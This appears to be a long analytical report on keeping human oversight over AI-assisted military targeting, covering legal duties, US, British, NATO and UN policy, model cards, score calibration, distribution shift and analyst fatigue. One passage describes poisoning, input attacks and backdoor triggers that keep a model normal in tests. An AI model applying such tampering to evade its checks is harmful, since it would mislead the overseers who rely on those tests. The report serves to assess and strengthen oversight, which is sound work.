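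Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. To do this, a person needs a current view of the target and a working way to stop the attack for as long as it can still be stopped. A drone that completes its attack after jamming has cut its link provides neither, so its operators have to restrict the area, duration and types of target beforehand, or have the drone abort instead. Software can also strengthen precautions. In a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried in June 2026, several targeting experts hoped that automated comparison with public maps might flag anomalies for human review.

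For the vehicle at the road junction, a commander could require, at a minimum, that an officer has seen an image less than ten minutes old, identified the vehicle as military from it, received a current estimate of the people nearby and judged that the expected harm would not be excessive. A named person must also be able to stop the attack until launch. The ten-minute limit is only an example. It might be longer for a bunker, and a moving vehicle would need continuous tracking.

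Air defence complicates this, because people can sometimes make these judgements before any particular target exists. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that in 2025 the Chair of the expert group asked delegations whether humans could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target, and which factors should decide the amount and timing of control. The answer probably depends on which facts people can know in advance. A commander defending an empty stretch of desert against ballistic missiles can judge beforehand that anything on a ballistic path is a missile and that intercepting it will endanger few civilians, but nobody can judge in the morning who will be standing at a road junction in the afternoon.

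### American policy between approval and monitoring

US policy gives planners less guidance on fixed limits than the public debate suggests. The main document, the January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that their design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

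The phrase sets a requirement for the design of a weapon and does not specify any step of the targeting cycle, so a crew could have a well-designed system and still approve targets without thinking. Because the directive concerns weapon systems, software that only nominates targets for people to consider may fall outside it. An adaptive weapon could pass the review if the reviewers found each of its settings appropriate. Any programme that needs a definite minimum has to write its own.

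In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures US forces use to decide what to fire at. The Pentagon did not release the document, but Bloomberg reviewed it and described a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter contrasts current "human in the loop" practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. Elsewhere, the doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them.

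Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This statement and the doctrine can both be true, since the official was describing present practice and the chapter describes a possible future. The statement also does not define "critical", so a force could treat authorisation as critical and detection as routine, then let any number of detections through unchecked without contradicting it.

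The move from initiating to monitoring would put the human on the loop. This matters greatly for the legal duties because a monitor can judge proportionality only if the system gives them the relevant information and enough time before the weapon takes effect. If the software opens an attack on the vehicle and gives the officer ten seconds to object, the officer has a veto but probably can't assess proportionality. An arrangement that relies on monitoring should therefore set a minimum time and list what the display must show, and both should be tested with real officers.

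The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline is 3 September. The firm thought the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The memorandum does not tell the Pentagon whether to keep the directive's words about human judgement, but it does require AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A system that attacks without prior approval could meet that definition.

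No updated directive appears to have become public by early December 2026. That is weak evidence that none exists, since the targeting doctrine changed in April and the public learned of it only in June. Meanwhile, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that an internal memo had set deadlines for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. Anyone who approves an adaptive arrangement under US rules should record which version of the directive they applied and repeat the comparison after each annual review.

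### Britain and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement may be real-time supervision or limits that people set in advance. Involvement is arguably a weaker requirement than judgement, the term in the American wording, since a person can be involved by pressing a button. But both phrases make the amount of human control depend on the situation, and neither sets a minimum.

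NATO's principles for responsible use of AI, which allies adopted in 2021, are broader still. They call for clear human responsibility and for people to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. For a planner, this means naming a responsible person and providing a control to stop the system.

The lack of a common minimum is a practical problem for coalitions. If a British analyst passes a detection to an American fires cell, the officers there need to know which checks it has already had, and they cannot learn that from the phrase "context-appropriate". The partners would have to agree on specific checks before the operation, and the safest agreement is to apply the strictest partner's minimum to every target passed between forces.

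### What the expert group agreed in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. From 2024 to 2026, its expert group on autonomous weapons worked on elements of a possible instrument and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of states at 128.

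The draft of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures to achieve it, several of which could go straight into an oversight minimum:

- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- People limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in real time.
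- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it destroys or disables itself.

The legal status of these measures was disputed throughout. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the Chair moved the phrase about judgement and control from the section on existing law to one on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. This made it harder to argue that states already had to meet that standard.

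The text became weaker in the final week. In United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial machine transcript of the 3 September session, the Chair explains his cuts. He removed a paragraph on manufacture and related matters because some delegations rejected the treaty language of "shall", while "should" risked diluting existing obligations. He also replaced a duty to ensure understanding with a duty to ensure that something *can* be understood. When he presented the adopted report a week later, in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described a requirement of control and human judgement, together with measures for exercising it, but did not use the word "context-appropriate". Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. A specification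 that quotes the elements should use the final report, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists on its meeting page as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, not an earlier draft.

On the last day, 4 September, the Chair made two points that bear on adaptive arrangements, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. The first was that the group's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, whatever its intended purpose or primary function. On that understanding, a weapon that can attack without approval would count as autonomous even while it is set to wait for approval. The Chair also distinguished a specific formation that personnel have identified from a class of objects within which the system chooses its own targets. For example, personnel who order an attack on a tank company they have tracked since dawn have chosen the target themselves, whereas an order to attack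 any tank in a valley leaves the choice to the system.

The December draft did not define mission parameters. If the oversight level is one of them, software that lowers it without human approval would breach the measure. Türkiye stated for the record that the provision does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a human authorised earlier. On that reading, a commander could approve a range of levels and let software change the level within that range. A cautious design satisfies both readings by letting software raise the level by itself but requiring a human to confirm each reduction.

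The convention's states parties then held a Review Conference, which ended early on 21 November 2026. A News reported that they gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, adds that most countries wanted binding rules but the United States and Russia opposed them, and that delegations replaced "negotiate" with "develop" after objections. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and insisted that a binding instrument remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. A force that wants a minimum level of oversight will probably have to take it from existing law and its own policy until the end of 2028, and perhaps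 for much longer.

### One minimum for everyone, or room to judge

The dispute over wording reflects a disagreement about whether any fixed limit can suit all uses. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important but that states should choose its forms and methods. Türkiye denied that control and human judgement create a new legal standard or require constant direct control in every phase. According to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March 2026, the United States and Russia, among others, considered existing law sufficient.

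Missile defence is a strong example for those who favour flexibility. Requiring a human to approve every engagement would have ruled out Patriot's automatic mode even against ballistic missiles, where crews needed it, but permitting that mode everywhere would not have protected the aircraft that crews shot down. Requiring the same amount of human approval for all weapons does seem to be a mistake.

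The ICRC's proposals largely avoid this difficulty, because they limit what an autonomous weapon may attack without specifying the number of approvals. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by people's presence or whose target profile represents people, and to restrict all others to attacking objects that are military by nature. An automatic missile defence system would comply. The main reason for the ban is that a sensor may not recognise when a soldier is wounded or surrendering and therefore protected. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups.

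However, limits on target types do not prevent misidentification. The Patriot crew mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which is clearly military by nature. Such limits protect people only when the classifier is right, so a force would still need to check its accuracy.

Under a semi-autonomous default, humans approve every attack unless a narrow exception, known in advance, applies. This is a compromise between uniformity and flexibility. Amoroso and Tamburrini have proposed a graded scheme of this sort. It suits adaptive teaming because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants fewer checks. The objection is that exceptions grow, and that each state would interpret them for itself. Austria has warned that many different national approaches could undermine international law. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked for binding prohibitions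 and controls for much the same reason.

The disagreement matters less to a commander than to a diplomat, because a single force can require human approval by default, list the exceptions and publish them to its own staff even if states remain free to choose. A treaty would help with the harder question of what to do when an enemy accepts no such limit and gains time as a result. Existing law does not let a force drop its duties for that reason, though it takes account of what is feasible under attack.

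### Who answers for the level of checking

Suppose software classifies a farm lorry as a tank with a score of 0.97. The analysts are busy, so the adaptive rule lets the detection skip re-inspection by an analyst. An officer authorises the strike after two minutes, and four civilians die. Under the December draft, responsibility cannot pass to machines, and the revised US doctrine makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of operations in their area and for compliance with the law of war. These general principles are clear, but it is much less clear who is responsible for the decision to skip re-inspection.

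The state answers for unlawful acts of its armed forces, whichever individual was at fault. Criminal liability is much narrower, because prosecutors generally have to show that someone acted with intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessly. In the lorry case, the officer trusted the process, the commander chose a risk tolerance within the permitted range, and the designers built a rule that had performed well in tests. It is quite possible that the deaths were avoidable but nobody committed a crime.

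Military discipline and inquiries can hold people responsible where criminal law cannot, but only if the force has assigned responsibility for each decision beforehand. That assignment should depend on what each person could know and change. The authority that approves the rule is responsible for the levels of oversight it sets in the conditions covered by the approval. The commander is responsible for the risk tolerance and for using the rule outside those conditions, for example after the first snow. The officer is responsible for the authorisation, given the information on the screen, while an analyst who never received the image bears no responsibility.

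Whoever approves the rule decides in advance, for perhaps thousands of targets, when a human will look. That is more responsibility than many organisations will want to give the approving authority. Approving the rule is similar to approving rules of engagement, which armed forces already treat as a serious act of command. If no senior person will sign for the rule, the force should keep the fixed check.

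It would be unfair to hold the commander responsible for a level of oversight that they couldn't see or overrule. It would also be unfair to put most of the blame on an officer who saw "tank, 0.97" on the screen and assumed that an analyst had confirmed it. Most of that fault lies with the people who designed and accepted the display. The display should show the officer which checks the target has had, and the officer should be able to send the target back for another check without justifying the delay.

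An inquiry will also need a record of the level of oversight in force, the version of the rule, the estimates that produced the level and the name of the person who authorised the range. The December draft calls for states to have mechanisms to investigate and report incidents, and the ICRC wants to keep the later draft's traceability requirement. If investigators have only the officer's approval on record, they will question the officer and may never learn that a rule had removed an earlier check.

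## Assessing the system: when its output can be relied on

The oversight minimum sets which checks must happen every time. Whether a detection needs further checks depends largely on how likely the software is to be wrong about it and how much harm an error would do. The system risk profile estimates both. A force can build it from three layers of evidence: what developers and testers established before deployment, how the current image compares with the ones they used, and how often recent outputs have proved wrong. These layers go out of date at different speeds, since test results may hold for a season but a cloud can obscure an image within a minute.

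### What a model card can establish

In *Trusting AI*, a US Army War College study, Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues (2023) recommend that developers supply a model card, a short standard document that describes what a model does, what data went into it and where users should not use it. Their sample card, made up for illustration, covers a neural network that identifies tracked vehicles in satellite photographs.

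| Entry | Sample card | Consequence for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | Main battle tank, self-propelled anti-aircraft vehicle, infantry fighting vehicle, self-propelled howitzer, minelayer, mine-clearing vehicle | There is no class for civilian tracked vehicles such as excavators |
| Image limits | Not for images below level 6 on a standard 0–9 quality scale (detail coarser than 0.75 m), or taken too far from vertical | Output from poorer images has no test results behind it |
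| Training data | 15,000 labelled images from 2000–2019 of three adversaries' vehicles, without one new tank type | Errors on the new tank are likely |
| Confidence bands | "Possibly" from 45%, "likely" from 55%, "very likely" from 80%, "almost certainly" from 95%; no label below 45% | The words are only as good as the scores behind them |
| Friend or enemy | No training to tell them apart | Someone else must establish whose vehicle it is |
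| Human control | An operator confirms or denies every identification | Skipping this check takes the model outside its intended use |

The card's human-control entry matters most for adaptive teaming. Before approving an arrangement that lets some detections skip the analyst, the approver needs new tests and a new card. The friend-or-enemy entry is easy to overlook. The software can correctly label one of the force's own tanks "main battle tank" with a score of 0.99, because the label identifies the type of vehicle, not which side it belongs to.

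The sample card also has gaps that a reviewer should not accept in a real one. Its performance section gives no error rates. The developers evaluated the model only by class, not by resolution or lighting. A reader cannot tell whether the model works as well at dusk as at noon, although its intended use covers every type of terrain.

A single accuracy figure would not fill the gap. Pfaff and colleagues imagine a set of 90 tanks and 10 self-propelled guns. A model that labels everything a tank is 90% accurate but finds no guns. A second model that finds all 10 guns but mislabels 10 tanks as guns is also 90% accurate. Recall, the share of real guns that a model finds, is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second. Precision, the share of "gun" labels that are correct, is only 50% for the second model. The card should give both measures for each class.

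The sample card's test images come from the same collection as its training images, and a test of this kind can greatly overstate how accurate a system will be in new surroundings. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to recognise 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images from two simple landscapes. The network correctly identified the vehicle in 96.8% of held-out images from those landscapes, but in only 22.8% of images from three new, cluttered landscapes.

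The background accounts for part of that fall. In a test where the landscapes did not change, Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image, and a network still identified the vehicle type correctly 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. On an older set of ten military vehicles, the figure was 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. The networks were evidently using the ground around the vehicles. In the new landscapes, this lowered their accuracy, and showing only the vehicle raised it from 22.8% to 30.8%.

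One preprint on radar images, mostly of civilian vehicles, doesn't establish the error rates of a tank detector that uses photographs. But it suggests asking the developers whether they tested the detector on places and seasons left entirely out of training, or only on unseen images from places they had trained on.

### How an unfamiliar object gets a high score

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class. Suppose that for a photograph of a tank these numbers are 5 for "main battle tank", 1 for "howitzer" and 0 for each of the other four classes. Softmax turns each number into a score by dividing its exponential by the sum of all six exponentials. Here the exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7 and 1 for each of the other four classes, which add up to 155.1. The score for "main battle tank" is therefore 148.4 ÷ 155.1, or about 0.96.

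Only the differences between the raw numbers affect this result, so if all six were lower by 10, the score would still be 0.96. An image that fits none of the classes well can therefore score as high as a clear photograph of a tank, as long as it fits "tank" much better than the others. The six scores must add up to one, and softmax has no score for "something else".

An excavator has tracks, a turning cab and a long arm. Training on the six military classes adjusts the network to tell them apart, and an arm that resembles a gun barrel may count heavily for "tank" over "minelayer". The score rises with how strongly the image favours one class over the others, so it can be high even when the image barely resembles anything in the training set. Developers can reduce the problem by also training on backgrounds and civilian vehicles. The sample model's 45% cut-off will also filter out some excavators,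 but not one that scores 96%.

### Testing what 0.95 means

Of 1,000 detections with a score of 0.95, about 50 are wrong if the score is calibrated. If only 70% are correct, 300 are wrong. The officer's screen shows 0.95 in both cases, so somebody has to compare detections with what was on the ground to find out whether the score is calibrated.

Testers do this with images whose contents they know. They sort the detections into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share that is correct. The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages the gaps and gives more weight to fuller bins:

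ECE = sum over all bins of (detections in bin ÷ all detections) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|

For the 1,000 detections with 70% accuracy, the error is 0.25. If the test also includes 9,000 detections with a score of 0.60, of which exactly 60% are correct, the error drops to 0.025, even though the scores of the top 1,000 are as inaccurate as before. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a similar weakness in object detection, where large numbers of low-scoring detections cluster near zero. A reviewer should therefore ask for the gap between score and accuracy in each score band, especially the highest.

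Scores can be well calibrated and still not help anyone choose which detections to check. A model that gives every detection a score of 0.90 and is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, but no one can use its scores to tell which detections are more likely to be wrong. To test how well scores rank detections by reliability, evaluators measure the error rate among the highest-scoring detections, then repeat this for larger and larger shares. *RiO-DETRv2* (2026) presents a detector for aerial images whose calibration improved while its ranking stayed about the same, so a card needs results for both.

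Calibration also depends on the mix of objects in the area. Suppose 90% of tanks and 2% of excavators score 0.95 or more. In a test with 500 of each, 450 tanks and 10 excavators reach that score, so 98% of the high-scoring detections are correct. In a district with 10 tanks and 990 excavators, 9 tanks and about 20 excavators reach it, so only 31% are correct, even though the software and image quality are the same. A version of this problem affected Patriot in 2003, when there were few real targets and many friendly aircraft.

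Even a calibrated confidence score of 0.95 may not be good enough, because it implies a 5% error rate. In the invented queue, the error rate for detections that skipped re-inspection had to stay below about 2.3%. To be 95% confident that a band of scores meets that limit, a staff needs to check about 130 detections, taken at random from similar conditions, and find no errors. If the sample contains errors, it has to be larger.

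Calibration tests of reported detections do not cover vehicles that the software missed, because a missed vehicle has no confidence score to test. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that detectors give no explicit estimate of uncertainty for areas where they report nothing. An area with no detections may therefore still contain vehicles, such as those hidden under nets.

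### Comparing today's image with the test images

For the second layer, Pfaff and colleagues propose a data-quality dashboard, which shows staff whether the images entering the model are fit for use. It has four indicators:

- Accuracy concerns the data, not the model: where an image came from, how secure its route was and whether anyone has reported a breach.
- Completeness means that the staff have all available imagery of the area and that no field the model requires is blank.
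- Consistency covers formats and plausible values, and also whether the images are statistically similar to the training data.
- Timeliness compares the age of the image with the commander's standard and shows when the next one is due.

Their example is the angle of the photograph. The point directly below a satellite is its nadir, and the further the satellite looks from it, the more of a vehicle's side it sees. The sample card excludes images more than "25%" off nadir because performance drops rapidly beyond that limit. If the staff learn that the next pass will exceed it, they can arrange other collection in advance, and the commander can refuse to rely on identifications from that pass. This warning takes almost no effort to produce, because the angle is known before the satellite takes the picture.

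However, the unit needs correcting, because off-nadir angles are normally given in degrees. If the developers meant a slope of 25%, the limit is about 14 degrees, and staff who read it as 25 degrees would accept images the developers had excluded.

In Shaya's radar experiments, with the amount of training data fixed, average accuracy fell from 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away to 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Networks trained at a single angle reached 83% to 89% at that angle. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

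A dashboard that shows good coverage for most vehicles can hide a gap for a few. In another experiment, Shaya gave a network images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but the nearest images of 10 other types were 45 degrees away. The network recognised only 9% of the test images of those 10 types, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at the test angle. It labelled 89.5% of them as one of the 30 types. Accuracy on the 30 was 69%, so a user would have had little reason for suspicion. Shaya calls the errors confident misidentifications, but the experiment counted labels and not confidence scores, so it doesn't show how confident the network's output was.

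Shaya suggests comparing the angle of each image with the nearest training angle for every type the vehicle might be, and sending the image to an analyst if the gap is large. Checking only the type the software names would miss most of the errors above, because the software usually named one of the 30 types with images at that angle. The rule is sensible and takes little effort to apply, but it cannot help with an excavator if the training set contains none, because excavators are then not among the types to compare.

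### Scores in new conditions

When scores run too high, developers often use temperature scaling, which divides all the raw numbers by one constant before softmax. Dividing by 2 turns the 0.96 in the tank example into 0.68. Developers choose the constant using labelled images, so it suits conditions like those in the images. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detection across different settings, reports that calibration often breaks when the setting changes and is difficult to repair without labelled images from the new one. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which uses driving data, describes the same failure and proposes correcting scores according to how densely the training data cover cases like the current one.

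Results from overhead and military-related imagery are similar but limited. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) compared methods that label satellite images pixel by pixel and found that they tended to be overconfident under cloud. In *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026), a study of drone detection, the calibration error was 0.082 with infrared alone and about 0.057 with colour images, either alone or combined with infrared. The study also warns that if nearly every test image contains a drone, a model that confidently reports one will look well calibrated regardless of how good it is. A force should therefore want separate calibration figures for each sensor and type of weather, from tests that include many images without targets.

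Software might instead raise an alarm when an image is unlike its training data. Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tried this with aerial photographs of civilian scenes in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained three classifiers on one collection and tested them on two others, where accuracy fell from about 98% to between 84% and 93%.

In tests with one classifier and one of the new collections, six methods judged each image separately. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, they would pick out the unfamiliar one 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The top softmax score, one of the six methods, would do so 72% of the time. With the threshold set for a true-positive rate of 95%, false-positive rates were 83% to 88%. The alarm would then go off for most images of either kind, and analysts would soon ignore it.

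Statistical tests on batches of 16 to 64 images generally did better, especially with larger batches. They are suited to checking whether the whole stream of images has changed, for example when many detections arrive after the first snow. They do not identify which image is unusual, and they cannot be used on a single vehicle at a road junction because there is no batch to test. An alarm also does not prove that the classifier is wrong, since the classifiers were still right on most of the unfamiliar images.

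Methods for detecting unfamiliar objects may improve. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RS-OOD*, argue that existing techniques and benchmarks suit remote sensing poorly, and report better results with a method that combines images and text. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) says that 3D applications have received relatively little attention. A harder problem is that unfamiliar objects that closely resemble a known class remain difficult to separate from it (*Known Meets Unknown*, 2025). These are the worst cases for targeting, because an excavator is most likely to be attacked when it looks like a tank.

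### What recent results add

Analysts' corrections are the third layer. Pfaff and colleagues suggest checking how often analysts overturn detections with a given score. If a score of 0.80 is calibrated, analysts should overturn roughly 20% of the detections that carry it. A much higher or lower rate is a reason to investigate.

The rate at which analysts overturn the software's detections depends on the analysts as well as the software. If 20% of detections are wrong and analysts catch 80% of the errors, they overturn 16% of all detections. If they approve everything, the same software looks perfect. Judging its accuracy therefore requires a sample of detections that people have carefully checked against other information, including some that skipped the normal check.

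Commanders most want recent results when conditions have just changed, but there may be none yet. Estimating accuracy without checked cases is not yet a dependable substitute. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten methods for doing this on 29 datasets and found them effective for some changes, such as artificially corrupted images, but not for the full range of complex real-world ones. If no cases have been checked since the first snowfall, for example, the error rate in snow should be recorded as unknown.

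### An enemy who wants the score to be wrong

Calibration describes a model's average performance on test images, which normally aren't chosen to cause errors, but an enemy can cause errors deliberately. Pfaff and colleagues distinguish poisoning, which alters the training data, from input attacks, which alter what a deployed model receives. Poisoning could make a model ignore one class of vehicle, so that it never produces an alert. In their example of an input attack, a small piece of tape on a stop sign made self-driving cars misread it as a speed sign. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, also describes tampering that leaves a model's behaviour normal in tests and changes it only when a particular trigger appears in use. Researchers have observed these failures in experiments with advanced AI models, but that doesn't establish how common the failures would be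 in war.

The enemy can also use much simpler deception, such as decoys. A good decoy looks like a tank, so it should score 0.95. If 300 of the 1,000 detections are decoys, at least 300 are wrong, however well calibrated the system was in tests. The errors will also be concentrated where the enemy wants munitions to go or, with concealment, where it wants nobody to look.

The risk profile therefore needs evidence from outside the image, such as a second type of sensor, the data's origin or intelligence about enemy deception. A decoy that works in a photograph may fail in a thermal image, although a careful enemy will prepare for both. The sample model card also records whether anyone has captured a device that runs the model, since an enemy could use a captured copy to practise against it. A credible report of decoys in the area should raise the estimated error rate immediately, even if every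 score stays high.

### How much harm an error would do

Two detections with the same 5% chance of being wrong can differ greatly in how much harm an error would cause. *A Qualitative Risk Evaluation Model for AI-Enabled Military Systems*, a chapter by Panwar, ranks systems by the harm that a malfunction could cause. It ranks weapons by five features: whether sensing, deciding and shooting happen on one platform, across a network or in a swarm; the degree of autonomy; whether the weapon is nuclear; whether it is purely defensive; and what it targets. The chapter reduces the 108 possible combinations to ten classes, then adds two classes for decision support and ranks all 12 on five levels.

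| Level | Systems |
|---|---|
| 1. Unacceptable | Fully autonomous weapons that are nuclear, seek out people or continue learning in use |
| 2. High | Semi-autonomous nuclear weapons, armed swarms, other fully autonomous weapons on a single platform, and the decision-making parts of fully autonomous networks |
| 3. Medium | Other semi-autonomous weapons, purely defensive autonomous weapons, and the sensors and shooters of autonomous networks |
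| 4. Trust requirements | Critical decision support, such as software that suggests attack options |
| 5. Negligible | Other decision support, such as logistics and maintenance |

In this scheme, "fully autonomous" includes weapons that a human supervises on the loop. A non-nuclear, offensive missile system can therefore move from medium to high risk if it no longer waits for human approval and only allows a veto. Panwar recognises that software can switch a weapon between such modes and that an outside observer may not be able to tell which is active. An approving authority should rank an adaptive weapon by the least supervised mode it can enter.

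The ranking leaves out likelihood, so a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time falls into the same class as one that is wrong 30% of the time if they do the same job. It also excludes cyber and electronic weapons, use by terrorists, and operations short of open conflict. It assumes that armed forces intend to act responsibly, so the estimate leaves out careless use.

The most doubtful choice for targeting software is to rank all decision support below all weapons. Panwar does so because decision-support systems do not release weapons directly and have a human in the loop. But this ranks a system that nominates a farm lorry as a target below a purely defensive gun that shoots down rockets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways reject the presumption that decision support preserves human judgement, because the software has already framed the choice by the time a person sees it.

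Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) includes another five-tier hierarchy, centred on testing and assurance. Rankings like these help decide how much testing a type of system needs before anyone fields it. But a system's ranking is the same whether the vehicle it detects is in an empty field or beside a clinic, so the profile also needs a current estimate of who would be hurt if that detection were wrong.

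The profile should record likelihood and consequence separately. A 20% chance of killing one civilian and a 1% chance of killing twenty both give an expected 0.2 deaths, but they require different responses. In the first case, another look at the image may settle the doubtful identification. It would help little in the second, where the detection is already 99% certain and waiting for people to leave or choosing a smaller munition would help more.

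For the vehicle under the trees, suppose the score is 0.95, the image is outside the card's angle limit, and intelligence reports decoys nearby. Analysts have checked 12 similar detections in the district and found 2 errors, which is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 2% to 48%. There are houses within 100 metres. Averaging these entries would let the high score offset the bad angle, even though the bad angle is a reason to distrust the score. The profile should record the error rate as unknown, quite possibly far above 5%, and the consequence of an error as severe.

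## Assessing the operator: when human review is real

The vehicle under the trees clearly needs a human check because the system's error rate is unknown and there are houses within 100 metres. But the check helps only if the analyst can find a mistake and stop it from going further. An analyst who has been awake for 20 hours, or who sees only a label and a score, may add little beyond formal approval.

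### Four conditions for a check to count

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what a person needs in order to oversee an AI system effectively. They write about high-risk AI in general and take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They name four conditions:

- Causal power means that the person can change what the system does or what follows from it.
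- Epistemic access means that the person knows enough about the situation, including the risk and the action that would reduce it.
- Self-control means that the person can decide on any available course of action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests.

A check fails if any one of these conditions is missing, however well the others are met. A rested and well-trained analyst has no causal power if the fires cell routinely ignores the analyst's rejections. An officer given only a name and 20 seconds to decide lacks epistemic access. A reviewer can also have the wrong intentions without malice. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both prevent unfair hiring and pick the best candidates, and an analyst whose unit is judged by the number of targets it produces has a similar conflict.

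The conditions come from philosophical accounts of moral responsibility, not from experiments. Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough in a given setting. For targeting, the oversight minimum has to set that threshold.

Causal power and much of epistemic access depend on the workplace, so they are roughly the same for every analyst on the shift. A force can test them before it approves an arrangement, for example by having an analyst reject a detection during an exercise and checking whether the rejection stops anything. The operator risk profile then has to cover what varies from person to person and from hour to hour.

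### Slow and fast parts of the profile

Some entries in the profile change over months and others within minutes.

| Entry | Cheapest useful evidence | How quickly it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with these vehicles and this terrain | Results on test images of each type and season | Months |
| Knowledge of the system's faults | A short test on the current model card | With each software update |
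| Fatigue | Hours awake, hours on shift and time of day | Hours |
| Stress | The analyst's own report, and recent events such as an attack on the base | Minutes to hours |
| Workload | Number of feeds, systems and other tasks per analyst | Minutes |
| Time per decision | Images waiting, divided among the analysts present | Minutes |

Skill needs a separate entry for each kind of task. An analyst with ten years' experience of tanks in the desert may never have seen one under snow. Knowledge of the system also needs its own entry, because an analyst can excel at recognising vehicles and not know that the model has no class for excavators. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people get better at spotting a system's errors after seeing such errors in training. The Patriot crews of 2003 had little such training.

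The last four rows need no body-worn sensors. If two analysts share 240 images in an hour, they have 30 seconds for each image, and a supervisor can work that out before either analyst is tired. A roster shows who is in the eleventh hour of a night shift. Neither fact proves that an analyst is reviewing badly, but both give warning early enough for a supervisor to act.

Time per decision is also the entry most open to dispute afterwards. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite Washington Post reporting to argue that early accounts of reviews lasting seconds in Gaza were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If the Israeli military has logs of how long each review took, they would help settle the question. A force that sets up an adaptive arrangement should keep such logs from the start.

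### Measuring workload, fatigue and stress

Behaviour is the most direct evidence, because it comes from the work itself. Response time can rule out a full review but cannot confirm one. If opening the full image and reading the intelligence takes at least 40 seconds, an approval after 20 seconds shows that the analyst did not do both. An approval after two minutes is only weak evidence that they did, since they may have spent the time on another screen. Response times are most useful when compared with the same analyst's usual times on images of similar difficulty.

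The number of test items an analyst misses is a better measure of review quality. Supervisors plant known false detections among the real ones and count how many each analyst catches. The software must remove each planted detection as soon as the analyst has dealt with it, or one that the analyst missed could become a target. Supervisors should also count how many correct detections the analyst rejects, because an analyst who rejects everything will catch every planted detection.

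Planted errors give results too slowly to show fatigue in one person on one day. Suppose an analyst reviews 60 images an hour and one in 20 is a planted error. An eight-hour shift then contains 24 of them, 12 in each half. If the analyst catches nine in the first half and seven in the second, the drop could easily be due to chance. Pooling results from many analysts over many weeks could show how much performance usually drops by the eighth hour, and the force could use that figure to set shift lengths.

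Self-report is quick and easy. An analyst can rate their own tiredness on a short scale every hour, and will often notice a problem before it appears in the results. But people who have slept badly for a week tend to get used to it and underrate how impaired they are, and anyone who expects trouble for admitting tiredness has a reason to understate it.

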